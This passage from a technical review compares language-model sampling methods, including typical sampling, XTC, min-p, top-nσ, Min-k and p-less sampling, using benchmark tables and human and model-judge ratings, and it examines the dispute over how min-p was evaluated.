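|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.28 | – | 4.12 | 0.13 | – | 4.31 |
| Beam search, width 5 | – | – | – | 0.14 | 0.90 | 4.35 |
| Pure sampling | 0.26 | 0.95 | 4.13 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 4.29 |
| T = 0.5, as labeled | 0.25 | 0.95 | 4.13 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 4.25 |
| Top-k, k = 30 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 4.13 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 4.31 |
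| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 4.09 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 4.29 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 4.09 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 4.26 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 4.13 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 4.26 |
| Typical, τ = 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 4.15 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 4.27 |
| Typical, τ = 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 4.13 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 4.32 |

### Whether it repeats less

According to the paper's abstract, typical sampling offers competitive quality "while consistently reducing degenerate repetitions" compared with nucleus and top-k sampling. On stories, it repeated less than top-k at either setting and less than nucleus sampling with p = 0.9. But nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 had the same repetition score as typical sampling with τ = 0.2 and a slightly lower score than typical sampling with τ = 0.95. Pure sampling repeated least if we exclude the questionable row labeled T = 0.5.

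Typical sampling's lead over top-k and the tighter nucleus setting (p = 0.9) probably reflects the choice of settings. The paper also reports the share of distinct n-grams in each story, which was 0.84 for both typical settings and for nucleus sampling with p = 0.95. These three settings had practically the same repetition scores. The share was only 0.80 to 0.82 for top-k and 0.79 for nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, so their settings were more restrictive, and a larger k might have removed the difference. The differences on summaries were even smaller, and beam search repeated no more than typical sampling with τ = 0.2. The source article largely determines what a summary says, which leaves less opportunity for repetition.

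There is better evidence for the narrower claim that a poorly chosen threshold risks less repetition with typical sampling than with nucleus sampling. When Meister and colleagues varied the settings, repetition depended much less on τ than on k or p, and most values of τ gave story repetition close to the human level.

The row labeled T = 0.5 is not usable evidence about low temperatures. Its stories had a perplexity of 25.34 under the model that wrote them, compared with 25.67 for pure sampling, although halving the temperature should lower perplexity sharply. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, halving it lowered perplexity from 38.1 to 2.6. A more detailed table in Meister and colleagues' paper labels the same row T = 0.9, but even lowering the temperature to 0.9 reduced perplexity to 11.1 in the later study. On summaries, the supposedly lower temperature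 had the higher perplexity, 7.10 against 6.46.

Another column seems to contain errors. It gives the stories' perplexity under a separate GPT-2 model, and the value is 11.77 for pure sampling, nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 and typical sampling with τ = 0.95, which is unlikely for three different sets of texts.

### Quality and coherence

The human ratings show no clear difference between the methods. Story ratings ranged from 4.09 to 4.15, each with a standard error of 0.02. If all nine methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a spread of about 0.06, the same as the observed spread. Summary ratings had a spread of 0.10 with standard errors of 0.03, which is also about what chance would produce. Meister and colleagues described typical sampling as on par with or better than the other methods, but these ratings only support the claim that it is on par.

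The raters may not have distinguished well between good and bad text. They gave pure sampling the same average score as nucleus sampling and nearly the same as human writers, yet the published example from pure sampling includes the phrase "sadistic rec thunking of time stopping magic circle".

It is also unclear which model the story ratings describe. The main table attributes its results to GPT-2 Large, but nearly all of its ratings match the medium model's averages in the detailed table. The large model's averages run from 4.32 to 4.40, and the highest is for Mirostat, a method that steers text towards a chosen perplexity. Even the human stories averaged 4.39 in the large-model ratings and 4.12 in the medium-model ratings, a difference of 0.27, which is more than four times the spread between methods in the main table.

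On coherence alone, typical sampling scored 0.03 to 0.08 points higher than nucleus sampling. The standard error of each difference is about 0.05, so the evidence for an advantage is weak, though the difference was in the same direction for both models.

The risk of low thresholds is clearer in the MAUVE scores. With τ = 0.2, MAUVE fell to 0.78 on stories and 0.72 on summaries, far below the scores of every other method. This is surprising because Meister and colleagues had picked τ = 0.2 for stories in a preliminary search that used MAUVE. That search used vectors from a smaller GPT-2, which may partly explain the discrepancy.

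The six-token example suggests why a low threshold could reduce the score. If human writers choose A 40% of the time and the sampler never does, the generated texts will differ systematically from human ones even if each text reads well. Nadeem and colleagues also found that quality fell sharply when a sampler could remove the most probable token at random. The raters in this experiment didn't notice a decline, perhaps because they saw individual texts, whereas MAUVE compares whole collections.

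### Later tests

Typical sampling has received little attention in recent comparisons. The most detailed results come from *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, which used Llama-3.2-3B to write counterparts to 2,000 human texts from 11 domains, each up to 512 tokens long. It tested typical and nucleus sampling at the same six thresholds. One of its measures of vocabulary diversity, MTLD, is the average number of words a text runs before the share of distinct words in that stretch falls below 0.72, so a higher value means less word repetition.

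| Threshold (τ or p) | Typical: MTLD | Nucleus: MTLD | Typical: perplexity | Nucleus: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 74.8 | 24.0 | 13.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 60.2 | 28.8 | 8.9 | 2.7 |
| 0.7 | 52.8 | 36.6 | 6.8 | 3.9 |
| 0.8 | 53.8 | 51.1 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.9 | 65.9 | 69.8 | 306.8 | 10.4 |
| 0.95 | 87.5 | 83.7 | 19.7 | 19.1 |

Human text had an MTLD of 94.6 and a perplexity of 14.3. The results support the claim that typical sampling is less sensitive to its threshold than nucleus sampling. As p falls, nucleus sampling approaches greedy decoding, and its vocabulary becomes much more repetitive. As τ falls, typical sampling increasingly favors tokens of average surprisal over the most probable ones, so diversity first drops and then recovers. The perplexity of 306.8 at τ = 0.9 is far above the neighboring values, and a few extremely improbable texts may have caused it.

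The two methods are almost indistinguishable at 0.95, the value that brings each closest to human diversity. At 0.3, typical sampling comes close to human perplexity, but this may not indicate good quality, since MAUVE scores were low at τ = 0.2 in the earlier experiments.

In *Advancing Decoding Strategies*, Sen, Sengupta and Dasgupta (2025) argue that typical sampling sometimes picks incoherent tokens when the context is ambiguous. They propose a variant that adjusts the entropy threshold during generation and considers how well a token's meaning fits the context. They report that its output is less repetitive and more fluent than that of existing methods. Because the variant changes several things at once, it is unclear from the improvement which part of the original rule was at fault.

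*Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared samplers on 29 open-weight models but didn't include typical sampling. At the default temperature of 1, most of the tested samplers performed about the same. Typical sampling would probably have done so too at a high threshold, where it closely resembles nucleus sampling.

### Removing likely tokens on purpose

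XTC, short for "Exclude Top Choices", deliberately removes likely tokens. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who also devised DRY, proposed it in 2024, and several programs for running models locally now include it. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) argue in *XTC* that a model often has several good continuations but puts too much probability on the most conventional one. Discarding unlikely tokens doesn't help then, because the good alternatives are already among the likely ones.

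XTC has two settings, a probability threshold and an activation rate. If fewer than two tokens reach the threshold, it does nothing. Otherwise, with a probability equal to the activation rate, it removes every token that reaches the threshold except the least probable one, then rescales the remaining probabilities.

With a threshold of 0.1, four of the six example tokens qualify. When XTC activates, it removes A, B and C, which leaves D with a probability of 0.50, E with 0.30 and F with 0.20. XTC is meant to favor D, but E and F also become five times as probable, and in a real vocabulary the same would happen to the whole tail. Truncating first prevents this. For example, after nucleus sampling with p = 0.85, XTC would leave only D.

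Weidmann and colleagues call typical sampling the closest relative of XTC, but say that it removes improbable tokens while XTC removes probable ones. This is accurate for high thresholds, but at τ = 0.2 typical sampling also removes the probable token A. The two methods differ more in when they act. Typical sampling applies its rule at every token, while XTC acts at random and only where at least two tokens are likely.

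XTC therefore can't break an established loop, because when one token has a probability of 0.98, no other token reaches the threshold. But it may prevent a loop from forming. If a token that would repeat an earlier sentence has a probability of 0.7 and an alternative has 0.15, XTC can remove the repeating token.

### What XTC does to text

The main experiment used Gemma 3 27B with 24 creative prompts and eight texts per prompt. At the strongest setting (a threshold of 0.1 and an activation rate of 1), the share of distinct 2-grams rose from 0.609 to 0.689, and the rate of repeated 3-grams fell from 0.082 to 0.049. Across four models, repeated 3-grams fell by 27% to 47%, although the reduction was barely distinguishable from chance for Llama 3.3 70B, which repeated little to begin with.

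In the same experiment, typical sampling with τ = 0.95 and nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 both produced fewer distinct 2-grams than the unmodified model at T = 1. Truncation is expected to lower diversity, and this result alone doesn't show whether the text became better or worse. Weidmann and colleagues nevertheless took it as evidence that truncation is the wrong remedy for bland text.

Much of the gain came from removing the most probable token. In a separate test, keeping only the least probable of the likely tokens raised the share of distinct 2-grams from 0.307 to 0.494. Removing just the top token raised it to 0.434, about two thirds of that improvement. Adding min-p truncation to XTC also reduced the repeated 3-gram rate from 0.048 to 0.035 and slightly increased diversity.

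In a blind comparison on 100 writing prompts, human raters found XTC text more creative than text from pure sampling at T = 1 in 62.3% of cases and less creative in 21.0%. On general quality and fluency, XTC won or tied in 84.4% of cases. Neither question covered coherence. Pure sampling also produced less diverse text, so the preference for XTC could come from its greater diversity rather than from the way it achieves it.

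XTC with a threshold of 0.05 and an activation rate of 0.75 produced a share of distinct 2-grams similar to that at a temperature of 1.3 (0.770 compared with 0.742), with fewer repeated 3-grams (0.038 compared with 0.054). The average difference in meaning between texts written for the same prompt was almost equal, at 0.352 for XTC and 0.356 for the higher temperature. A milder XTC setting seems to vary the wording more than the ideas, since it increased distinct 2-grams from 0.609 to 0.658 but the difference in meaning only from 0.291 to 0.293.

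XTC had a clearer advantage over a higher temperature in following instructions. On IFEval, which tests whether answers meet explicit requirements, Llama 3.3 70B scored 81.2% without XTC and 79.5% with the milder XTC setting. Raising the temperature to 1.15 increased distinct 2-grams by about the same amount but lowered the score to 72.4%. XTC leaves a token alone when the model is confident about it, whereas a higher temperature makes mistakes more likely at every token. Combining the higher temperature with truncation might have reduced the loss.

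XTC is risky when only one answer is right. Generated code passed significantly fewer tests at activation rates above 0.15, and the safe limit for extracting structured data was 0.20. XTC can also remove the token that ends a text or starts a new line, so Weidmann and colleagues recommend exempting those tokens.

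## The dispute over min-p sampling

Min-p sampling keeps every token that is at least a set fraction as probable as the most probable one. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed it as a way to generate creative text that stays coherent at high temperatures. For a fraction f, the candidate set is

V = {v : P(v) ≥ f · P(max)},

where P(max) is the probability of the most probable token. With f = 0.2, the threshold in the six-token example is 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08, so min-p keeps A to D. At T = 2 the threshold drops to 0.2 × 0.277 = 0.055 and all six tokens stay, provided the software applies temperature first. If it truncates first, min-p keeps A to D at every temperature.

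When temperature is applied before min-p, raising it makes min-p admit more tokens. Temperature raises each probability to the power 1/T, so a fraction f at temperature T admits the same tokens as a fraction f^T at T = 1. At T = 3, f = 0.05 admits tokens that were originally up to 8,000 times less probable than the top one. Ding, Li and colleagues describe min-p, top-k and nucleus sampling as extremely sensitive to temperature in *Min-k Sampling*.

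As temperature rises, nucleus sampling admits more tokens faster than min-p does, because it has to collect a fixed share of the total probability, and a high temperature moves much of that total into the tail. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with the next word in a sentence that defines a rainbow as the result of the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. At T = 1, "light" has a probability of 98.3% and "sunlight" 1.3%. At T = 3, "light" falls to 34.4%, and nucleus sampling also admits "water", "moisture" and many other tokens, while min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight".

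### The benchmark results

*Turning Up the Heat* had the 18th-highest review score at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. It concludes that min-p "consistently outperforms existing methods in both quality and diversity".

The main benchmarks were GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The table shows the percentage of questions Mistral 7B answered correctly, with p = 0.9 for nucleus sampling and f = 0.05 or 0.1 for min-p.

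| Benchmark and method | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, nucleus | 29.0 | 25.0 | 24.8 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| GPQA, min-p | 29.2 | 25.9 | 28.1 | 26.3 | 24.6 |
| GSM8K, nucleus | 36.1 | 27.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| GSM8K, min-p | 35.2 | 30.9 | 18.4 | 6.2 | 0 |

Min-p scored much higher than the other methods at high temperatures, but its scores there were still poor. Random guessing would score 25% on GPQA, so at T = 3 min-p mainly kept the model able to give a valid answer. On GSM8K, greedy decoding scored 39.4%, more than twice min-p's score at T = 1.5.

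The settings also explain part of the gap. Nguyen and colleagues point out that min-p at f = 0.1 and nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 are not equally strict. If the top five probabilities are 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%, nucleus sampling keeps three tokens and min-p keeps one. At a high temperature, the stricter setting removes more unsuitable tokens, which gives it an advantage on a mathematics test whichever sampling method is used.

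Their appendix shows how much the strictness of truncation matters. On GSM8K at T = 2, nucleus sampling rose from 0% at p = 0.9 to 12.1% with p = 0.5 and k = 177, and to 30.4% with p = 0.5 and k = 10. Both of the higher scores are well above the 6.2% for min-p in the main comparison. Min-p also improved with stricter settings, reaching 30.8% at f = 0.3 and 41.6% at f = 0.6. But f = 0.6 at T = 2 admits only tokens that were at least 36% as probable as the top one before temperature scaling. This is close to greedy decoding, so the high temperature can add little variety.

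### The first human study

For the first human study, Llama 3 70B wrote story openings at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. Fifty-four participants rated sets of three for quality and diversity on a scale of 1 to 10. The version of the paper that reviewers saw reported that min-p "consistently scored higher than top-p sampling across all settings" and that the difference was statistically significant.

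Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, found that a third of the scores in the published data were for a method the original min-p paper hadn't mentioned, temperature sampling without truncation. They also found that the significance test had pooled every setting. In half of the settings, nucleus sampling used p = 0.1, which keeps only the top token whenever that token has a probability of at least 10%. This is close to greedy decoding, and participants rated the diversity of the resulting stories at about 2 out of 10. Min-p's lead in the pooled test came largely from these settings.

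Schaeffer and colleagues therefore tested the other half separately, where nucleus sampling used p = 0.9 and min-p used f = 0.05. They compared min-p with each of the two alternatives on quality and diversity at each temperature, for a total of twelve tests. Five favored min-p at the usual 5% significance level, but when many tests are run, some can look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction therefore divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.4%. After this correction, the only significant result was that min-p had higher quality than temperature alone at T = 3.

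The Bonferroni correction is strict, and it tests whether min-p beat the other methods in at least one comparison. The paper had claimed that min-p did so in every comparison, which requires all twelve results to be significant. The weakest had a p-value of 0.378, so the claim clearly fails. Still, min-p had the highest average in all six combinations of temperature and measure. At T = 1, its quality score was 8.02, compared with 7.96 for temperature alone and 7.67 for nucleus sampling. The data are compatible with either a small advantage or none.

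The study's design limits both readings because all participants saw the same three stories for each setting. If a setting's three stories happened to be good, every participant would rate them highly, and adding participants would not correct the error.

Schaeffer and colleagues classified the participants' written comments by hand. They found that more participants preferred temperature alone than min-p, and that min-p was only slightly more popular than nucleus sampling.

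### The second human study

Nguyen and colleagues responded with a new study, which used different software, more usual settings for nucleus sampling and one complete story per setting. These are the average quality ratings:

| Setting | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature alone, first set | 7.43 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 6.67 | 7.37 | 1.23 |
| Min-p, f = 0.1 | 7.57 | 7.50 | 5.80 |
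| Temperature alone, second set | 7.20 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 7.20 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| Min-p, f = 0.05 | 7.33 | 6.03 | 1.27 |

Min-p still produced readable text in two conditions where nucleus sampling did not. Nguyen and colleagues took this to confirm min-p's main advantage, but conceded that quality was lower than at the best low temperatures. Schaeffer and colleagues objected that nobody looking for the best text would choose those conditions. At each method's best setting, the quality scores were 7.57 for min-p, 7.43 for temperature alone and 7.37 for nucleus sampling. The standard errors are 0.2 to 0.3, so these scores are practically equal.

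Small changes in the settings determine which method scores higher. At T = 2, nucleus sampling scored 7.37 with p = 0.9 but 1.37 with p = 0.95. Min-p's score also drops sharply, but at a higher temperature, when f is lowered from 0.1 to 0.05 at T = 3.

People raise the temperature to get more diversity, so the diversity ratings matter most for judging min-p at T = 2. With f = 0.1, its diversity rating barely rose, from 6.97 at T = 1 to 7.10 at T = 2. With f = 0.05, the paper reports a rise from 6.63 to 7.80. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the T = 2 rating as 5.80 from the published data, which would turn the gain into a loss. The revised paper still gives 7.80. Neither figure is a good measure of variety between stories, because participants saw only one story per setting.

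Nguyen and colleagues attributed the small differences in the first study to the order of operations. They wrote that the Transformers library, which they had used for that study, truncates before applying temperature, but Chen and Wang report the opposite order. The order can't explain why untruncated text scored 6.8 at T = 3 in the first study and 1.0 in the second, since that text was meant to be sampled without truncation. The cause may be another difference in the software, such as a default top-k limit in the first study. New instructions may also have contributed. Participants in the first study had given 7 or 8 out of 10 to a passage containing "water cascader down massive cavern", so Nguyen and colleagues told participants in the second to penalize incoherence.

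### Equal tuning on GSM8K

Schaeffer and colleagues also ran a much larger test on GSM8K, using nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, each before and after post-training. They compared temperature alone, top-k, nucleus and min-p sampling at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, with six settings for each truncation method.

To tune every method equally, they drew N settings at random for each one and recorded the best score. They repeated this 150 times for each N from 1 to 100 and averaged the results. Min-p showed no consistent advantage. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Schaeffer (2025) reported that the choice of method made little difference for 15 of the 18 models, and nucleus sampling did better for the other three. Nguyen and colleagues objected that the prompt format, which came from their own published notebook, suited only Llama models. A second run with the standard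 format gave nearly the same results, except that min-p led on the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

This is strong evidence that min-p doesn't raise the best achievable GSM8K score. It is weaker evidence about high temperatures, because it compares each method's best score, and many of the models scored highest at low temperatures, where the four methods behave almost alike.

The sweep also measured accuracy but not diversity. Nguyen and colleagues had plotted accuracy against diversity for Mistral 7B on GSM8K, much as the 2020 studies did for news text, and found that min-p scored higher than nucleus sampling on both. They measured diversity by converting the correct answers into vectors and estimating their entropy. The result covers one model and one task, but the reanalysis doesn't overturn it.

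### The model judge

For creative writing, GPT-4 Turbo compared texts from a small chat model, OpenChat 3.5, with texts the same model had written at T = 1 without truncation. At T = 1, min-p won 52.0% of the comparisons and nucleus sampling won 50.1%. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the min-p paper had reported the higher of two min-p scores and the lower of two nucleus scores. The unreported scores were 50.1% for min-p and 50.4% for nucleus sampling. All four scores are practically equal, since each has a 95% confidence interval of about ±3.7 points.

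At T = 1.5 with f = 0.1, min-p's win rate was 56.5%, significantly above half when taken alone, but the same setting with a different random seed won only 52.9%. Schaeffer and colleagues counted more than twice as many tested settings for min-p as for nucleus sampling, and more than ten times as many as for temperature alone. Testing more settings raises a method's best score on average, even if the method is no better. For example, if two equally good methods are tried at 20 and 2 settings, and each win rate has an independent random error of 1.9 points, as here, the first method's best score will be about 2.5 points higher on average.

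Another figure in the main comparison looks wrong. Temperature alone supposedly won 53.2% of its comparisons at T = 1.5, but nucleus sampling with p = 0.98, which at least removes part of the tail, won none of its 97 at that temperature.

The comparison was also indirect. Model judges can prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C, so win rates against a common opponent don't show which of two methods would win head to head. Nguyen and colleagues did compare the two methods directly, with GPT-4o as the judge. At T = 1, min-p scored higher for narrative flow in all six pairs of settings, by an average of 1.15 points out of 10. This test, which the reanalysis doesn't cover, is some evidence that min-p improves coherence at an ordinary temperature. But it used only three story prompts, and the settings within each pair weren't equally strict. One pair compared f = 0.2 with p = 0.99.

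### Corrections and later responses

Nguyen and colleagues restored the missing human ratings in March 2025, after peer review had ended. They also withdrew the claim that 54,000 GitHub repositories with 1.1 million stars used min-p. That claim came from a search that returned many false positives. Three of the four reviewers had cited the method's popularity in its favor. The revised paper lists the major programs that offer min-p, which shows that it is widely available but not how many people use it. Nguyen and colleagues removed the wording "across all settings", but they still claim consistent superiority in the conclusion.

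In *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, Schaeffer (2026) reported that conferences had repeatedly rejected the critique and that ICML had referred it for an ethics review. He called the adoption figures "fabricated", though his own evidence shows only a careless search.

Schaeffer also objected to the use of min-p in *Artificial Hivemind*, where Jiang and colleagues had found that it did little to make answers less alike. He argued that nobody had shown min-p to increase diversity, so its failure was no evidence about better decoding methods. This objection is only partly fair, because Jiang and colleagues used min-p at T = 2, a temperature that adds randomness whether or not min-p does. But he is right that one setting of one method can't show what decoding in general can achieve.

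### The case for high temperatures

The evidence that Nguyen and colleagues offered does not support their claim that min-p is consistently superior. Whether it is useful at high temperatures is still an open question. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the data weakly suggest an advantage there, though the text is worse at those temperatures than at ordinary ones.

Such an advantage could matter if a task needs more variety than T = 1 provides and can tolerate some loss of quality. Nguyen and colleagues cite an agent-training project whose researchers chose min-p with T = 1.5 and f = 0.3 because it produced more diverse training data with higher accuracy than the alternatives. For most writing, min-p at T = 2 should be compared with any method at T = 1, not with nucleus sampling at T = 2. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues have since tested min-p at high temperatures on newer models.

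A fair test would apply temperature and truncation in the same order for every method and try the same number of settings for each. It would choose each method's best setting on one set of prompts and compare those settings directly on another, with many stories per setting and a correction for the number of comparisons. Schaeffer found several of the same faults in the evaluation of p-less sampling, which has no truncation setting and was selected by ICLR for a talk in 2026. The human study compared p-less sampling at T = 2 with ordinary sampling at T = 1, so the temperature could account for any difference. On GSM8K with Llama 2 7B, p-less sampling scored 0.267 across temperatures from 0.5 to 2, while nucleus sampling reached 0.264 once the researchers tried p = 0.4.

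## High-temperature tests on recent models

The dispute over min-p left open whether some truncation rules keep text usable at temperatures where nucleus sampling fails. Two papers from late 2026 address this question. La Rosa measured accuracy on short problems, while Roush and colleagues tested long stories, coding agents and prompts of up to a million tokens. In both papers, the truncation rules performed about alike at T = 1 but very differently at higher temperatures, mainly because some rules admit far more tokens than others as temperature rises.

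### How candidate sets grow

Nucleus sampling with p = 0.85 kept four of the six example tokens at T = 1 and five at T = 2. A real vocabulary has a much longer tail, so the nucleus can grow far more. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and 50,000 others share the remaining 0.1 equally, a nucleus with p = 0.9 contains only the top token at T = 1. T = 2 takes the square root of every probability before rescaling, which reduces the top token's probability to 1.3% and raises the tail's total to 98.7%. The nucleus must now include about 45,000 tail tokens to reach 90%. Min-p with f = 0.1 still keeps only the top token, because each tail token is 0.15% as probable as the top token.

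Roush and colleagues had ten models write fiction and logged how many tokens each sampling rule kept after temperature was applied. The table gives the median per step.

| Rule | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 | Steps with a single candidate at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 2 | 41,508 | 89,581 | 46% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | about 50 | about 50 | about 50 | 0% |
| Top-H | 1 | 10 | 54 | 62% |
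| p-less | 1 | 1 | 21 | 93% |
| Min-p, f = 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 14 | 59% |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 52% |

Top-H adds tokens in order of probability until the set's entropy reaches 40% of the full distribution's entropy. Raising the temperature increases the full distribution's entropy, so the set grows quickly. At T = 2, the median number of tokens admitted by min-p and p-less was small, but both rules occasionally admitted thousands in a single step.

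Truncating before applying temperature prevents this growth. In the six-token example, the nucleus would keep A to D at every temperature, and T = 2 would only change their probabilities, to 34%, 27%, 21% and 17%. By default, llama.cpp truncates first, while Transformers and the common programs vLLM and SGLang apply temperature first. The same settings can therefore give readable text in one program and nonsense in another.

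### Rules that cancel out temperature

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Top-nσ*, proposed a rule that works on logits instead of probabilities. They had noticed that most of a model's logits roughly follow a bell curve, while the few plausible tokens lie far above it. Top-nσ keeps every token whose logit is within n standard deviations of the highest one:

V = {v : z(v) ≥ z(max) − nσ},

where σ is the standard deviation of all the logits in the vocabulary. Temperature divides every logit by T, so it also divides z(max) and σ by T. The condition becomes

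z(v)/T ≥ z(max)/T − nσ/T,

and multiplying both sides by T restores the original. Temperature changes the probabilities of the tokens in the set but can't add or remove any.

The logarithms of the six tokens' probabilities can serve as logits, and their standard deviation is 0.79. B lies 0.47 below A and C lies 0.98 below A, so n = 1 keeps A and B. At T = 2, the distances shrink to 0.24 and 0.49 and the standard deviation shrinks to 0.40, so the rule still keeps A and B.

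Top-nσ is closely related to min-p, because keeping logits within nσ of the highest is the same as keeping tokens at least exp(−nσ) times as probable as the top one. With σ = 1.9, which Tang and colleagues treat as a typical value, n = 1 corresponds to min-p with f = 0.15 at T = 1 and f = 0.39 at T = 2. The equivalent f rises with temperature by exactly enough to offset the flattening of the distribution.

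Tang and colleagues reported that Llama 3 8B scored 74.6% on GSM8K at T = 3 with top-nσ, 14.8% with min-p and 0% with nucleus sampling. They also reported that top-nσ beat greedy decoding on all four of their test sets, but its best score on GSM8K was 82.0%, against 81.3% for greedy decoding. Their percentages are all consistent with a sample of 256 questions, which would make that lead two questions.

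Ding and colleagues objected that σ depends mostly on thousands of tokens that have nothing to do with the context. Their method, Min-k, looks for a sharp drop near the top of the ranking instead. It sorts the logits from highest to lowest and cuts after the position i that maximizes

w(i) = (l(i) − l(i+1)) / (i · (l(1) − l(N))),

where l(i) is the i-th highest logit and N is the size of the vocabulary. Dividing by i favors drops near the top. Temperature cancels out here as well, because it scales both differences equally. Among the six tokens, the drop after A has the highest weight, so Min-k keeps only A. A fallback rule admits more tokens when the logits are nearly flat. The proof of temperature invariance doesn't cover this fallback, but the published algorithm applies temperature after truncation, which would make any rule invariant.

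Ding and colleagues compared five sampling methods on GSM8K with Llama 3 8B. At T = 1, all five scored between 75.4% and 77.4%. At T = 10, Min-k still scored 74.8% and top-nσ 73.8%, while top-k, nucleus and min-p sampling scored zero. Human raters compared 200 pairs of texts and preferred Min-k in 75 and top-nσ in 67, which isn't a significant difference.

*p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025) removes the truncation setting altogether. Its rule keeps tokens with a probability of at least Σ P(u)², the chance that two independent draws from the distribution produce the same token. For the six tokens, this threshold is 0.26 at T = 1, which keeps only A, and 0.19 at T = 2, which also keeps B. The candidate set therefore grows with temperature, as the logged set sizes also show, although La Rosa describes p-less sampling as unaffected by temperature.

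At ordinary temperatures, p-less sampling is close to greedy decoding, since 93% of logged steps had only one candidate token. Tan and colleagues used a model to judge stories that Llama 2 7B generated with each sampling method against stories sampled at T = 1 without truncation. At T = 1, p-less sampling won 55.1% of the comparisons and nucleus sampling won 62.1%. At T = 2, p-less sampling won 65.6% and nucleus sampling won none. With Mistral 7B, p-less sampling led at T = 1 as well as at T = 2, and its lead over min-p at T = 1 was about 2 points. Each figure is based on one story per prompt for 100 prompts, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better.

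### Accuracy on short problems

La Rosa examined whether truncation helps at commonly used temperatures, since most defaults lie between 0.6 and 1.0. He tested thirteen open-weight models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder set of ten-option questions. Every model answered 50 questions from each set, three times per setting, at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3.

Without truncation, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3. Llama-3.1-8B lost the most, falling from 48% to 10%. The other seven models lost at most 10 points. Recent models can still drop sharply. Of the two from 2026, Qwen3.5-9B lost 29 points and Gemma-4-E4B lost 5. Post-training seems to affect the size of the drop, because Hermes-3-8B, which has the same base model as Llama-3.1-8B, lost only half as much.

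At high temperature, the share of the six fragile models' responses that hit the limit of 1,024 tokens or contained no recognizable answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, while the share of wrong answers fell or stayed the same. One response began by explaining how to value an inventory and degenerated into strings such as "sieve Con Palette sediment conduit France". Llama-3.1-8B stated an answer in the requested form in only 19 of 150 responses at T = 1.3. Of those answers, 79% were correct, the same share as with greedy decoding on the same questions.

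This pattern fits Holtzman and colleagues' account of pure sampling, in which an unsuitable token creates a context that the model continues badly. Such a token is more likely to appear in a longer response. The MMLU-Pro responses were about twice as long as those on GSM8K, where only two of the thirteen models lost more than 12 points.

Truncation recovered most of the loss. These are the MMLU-Pro scores of Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four versions that store the model's weights at different precision:

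| Method | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 47.8% | 39.7% | 7.0% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 51.3% | 46.0% | 16.0% |
| Nucleus, truncating first | 50.3% | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 51.2% | 43.3% | 26.8% |
| Min-p, f = 0.05 | 51.2% | 50.8% | 39.5% |
| Min-p, truncating first | 51.2% | 50.2% | 43.5% |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 51.0% | 50.5% | 48.8% |

Changing the order of operations improved nucleus sampling by more than 21 points at T = 1.3 but made almost no difference at the two lower temperatures. Greedy decoding scored 54.0%, higher than any sampling method at any temperature, so on this task truncation only reduced losses that a lower temperature would have avoided.

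In the fragile models that La Rosa tested with truncation, the best method for each task brought accuracy to within six points of its level at T = 0.7. He picked the best method after seeing the results, so someone choosing in advance would recover somewhat less accuracy.

Truncation had no clear benefit at T = 0.7 or 1.0 in the six robust models he tested it on. The largest of 96 differences was 3.3 points. With only 50 questions per task, the data are compatible with a true gain of up to 9 points, so they are stronger evidence against large benefits than against modest ones. The MMLU-Pro questions all came from the business category, but results were similar when he retested three models on a second set from all 14 categories.

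Even robust models fail at a high enough temperature. At T = 2 without truncation, Gemma-3-12B lost 84 points on GSM8K. In this extended test, top-nσ kept all three models above half their original accuracy.

### Writing at ordinary and high temperatures

Roush and colleagues tested much longer outputs from 29 open-weight models with 1 to 122 billion parameters. Three of the five researchers, Roush, Nguyen and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, also wrote the min-p paper. Thoughtworks, the company where Tan and colleagues developed p-less sampling, paid for the work. Top-nσ, a rule that neither group developed, did best overall.

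Most of the writing scores come from a model judge, gpt-oss-120b, which rated 1,500-token passages on a scale of 1 to 10. A second judge, GLM-4.5-Air, gave very similar averages (correlation 0.92), so the results probably don't depend on the quirks of one judge. However, the two models may share preferences that human readers lack, and the researchers collected no human ratings.

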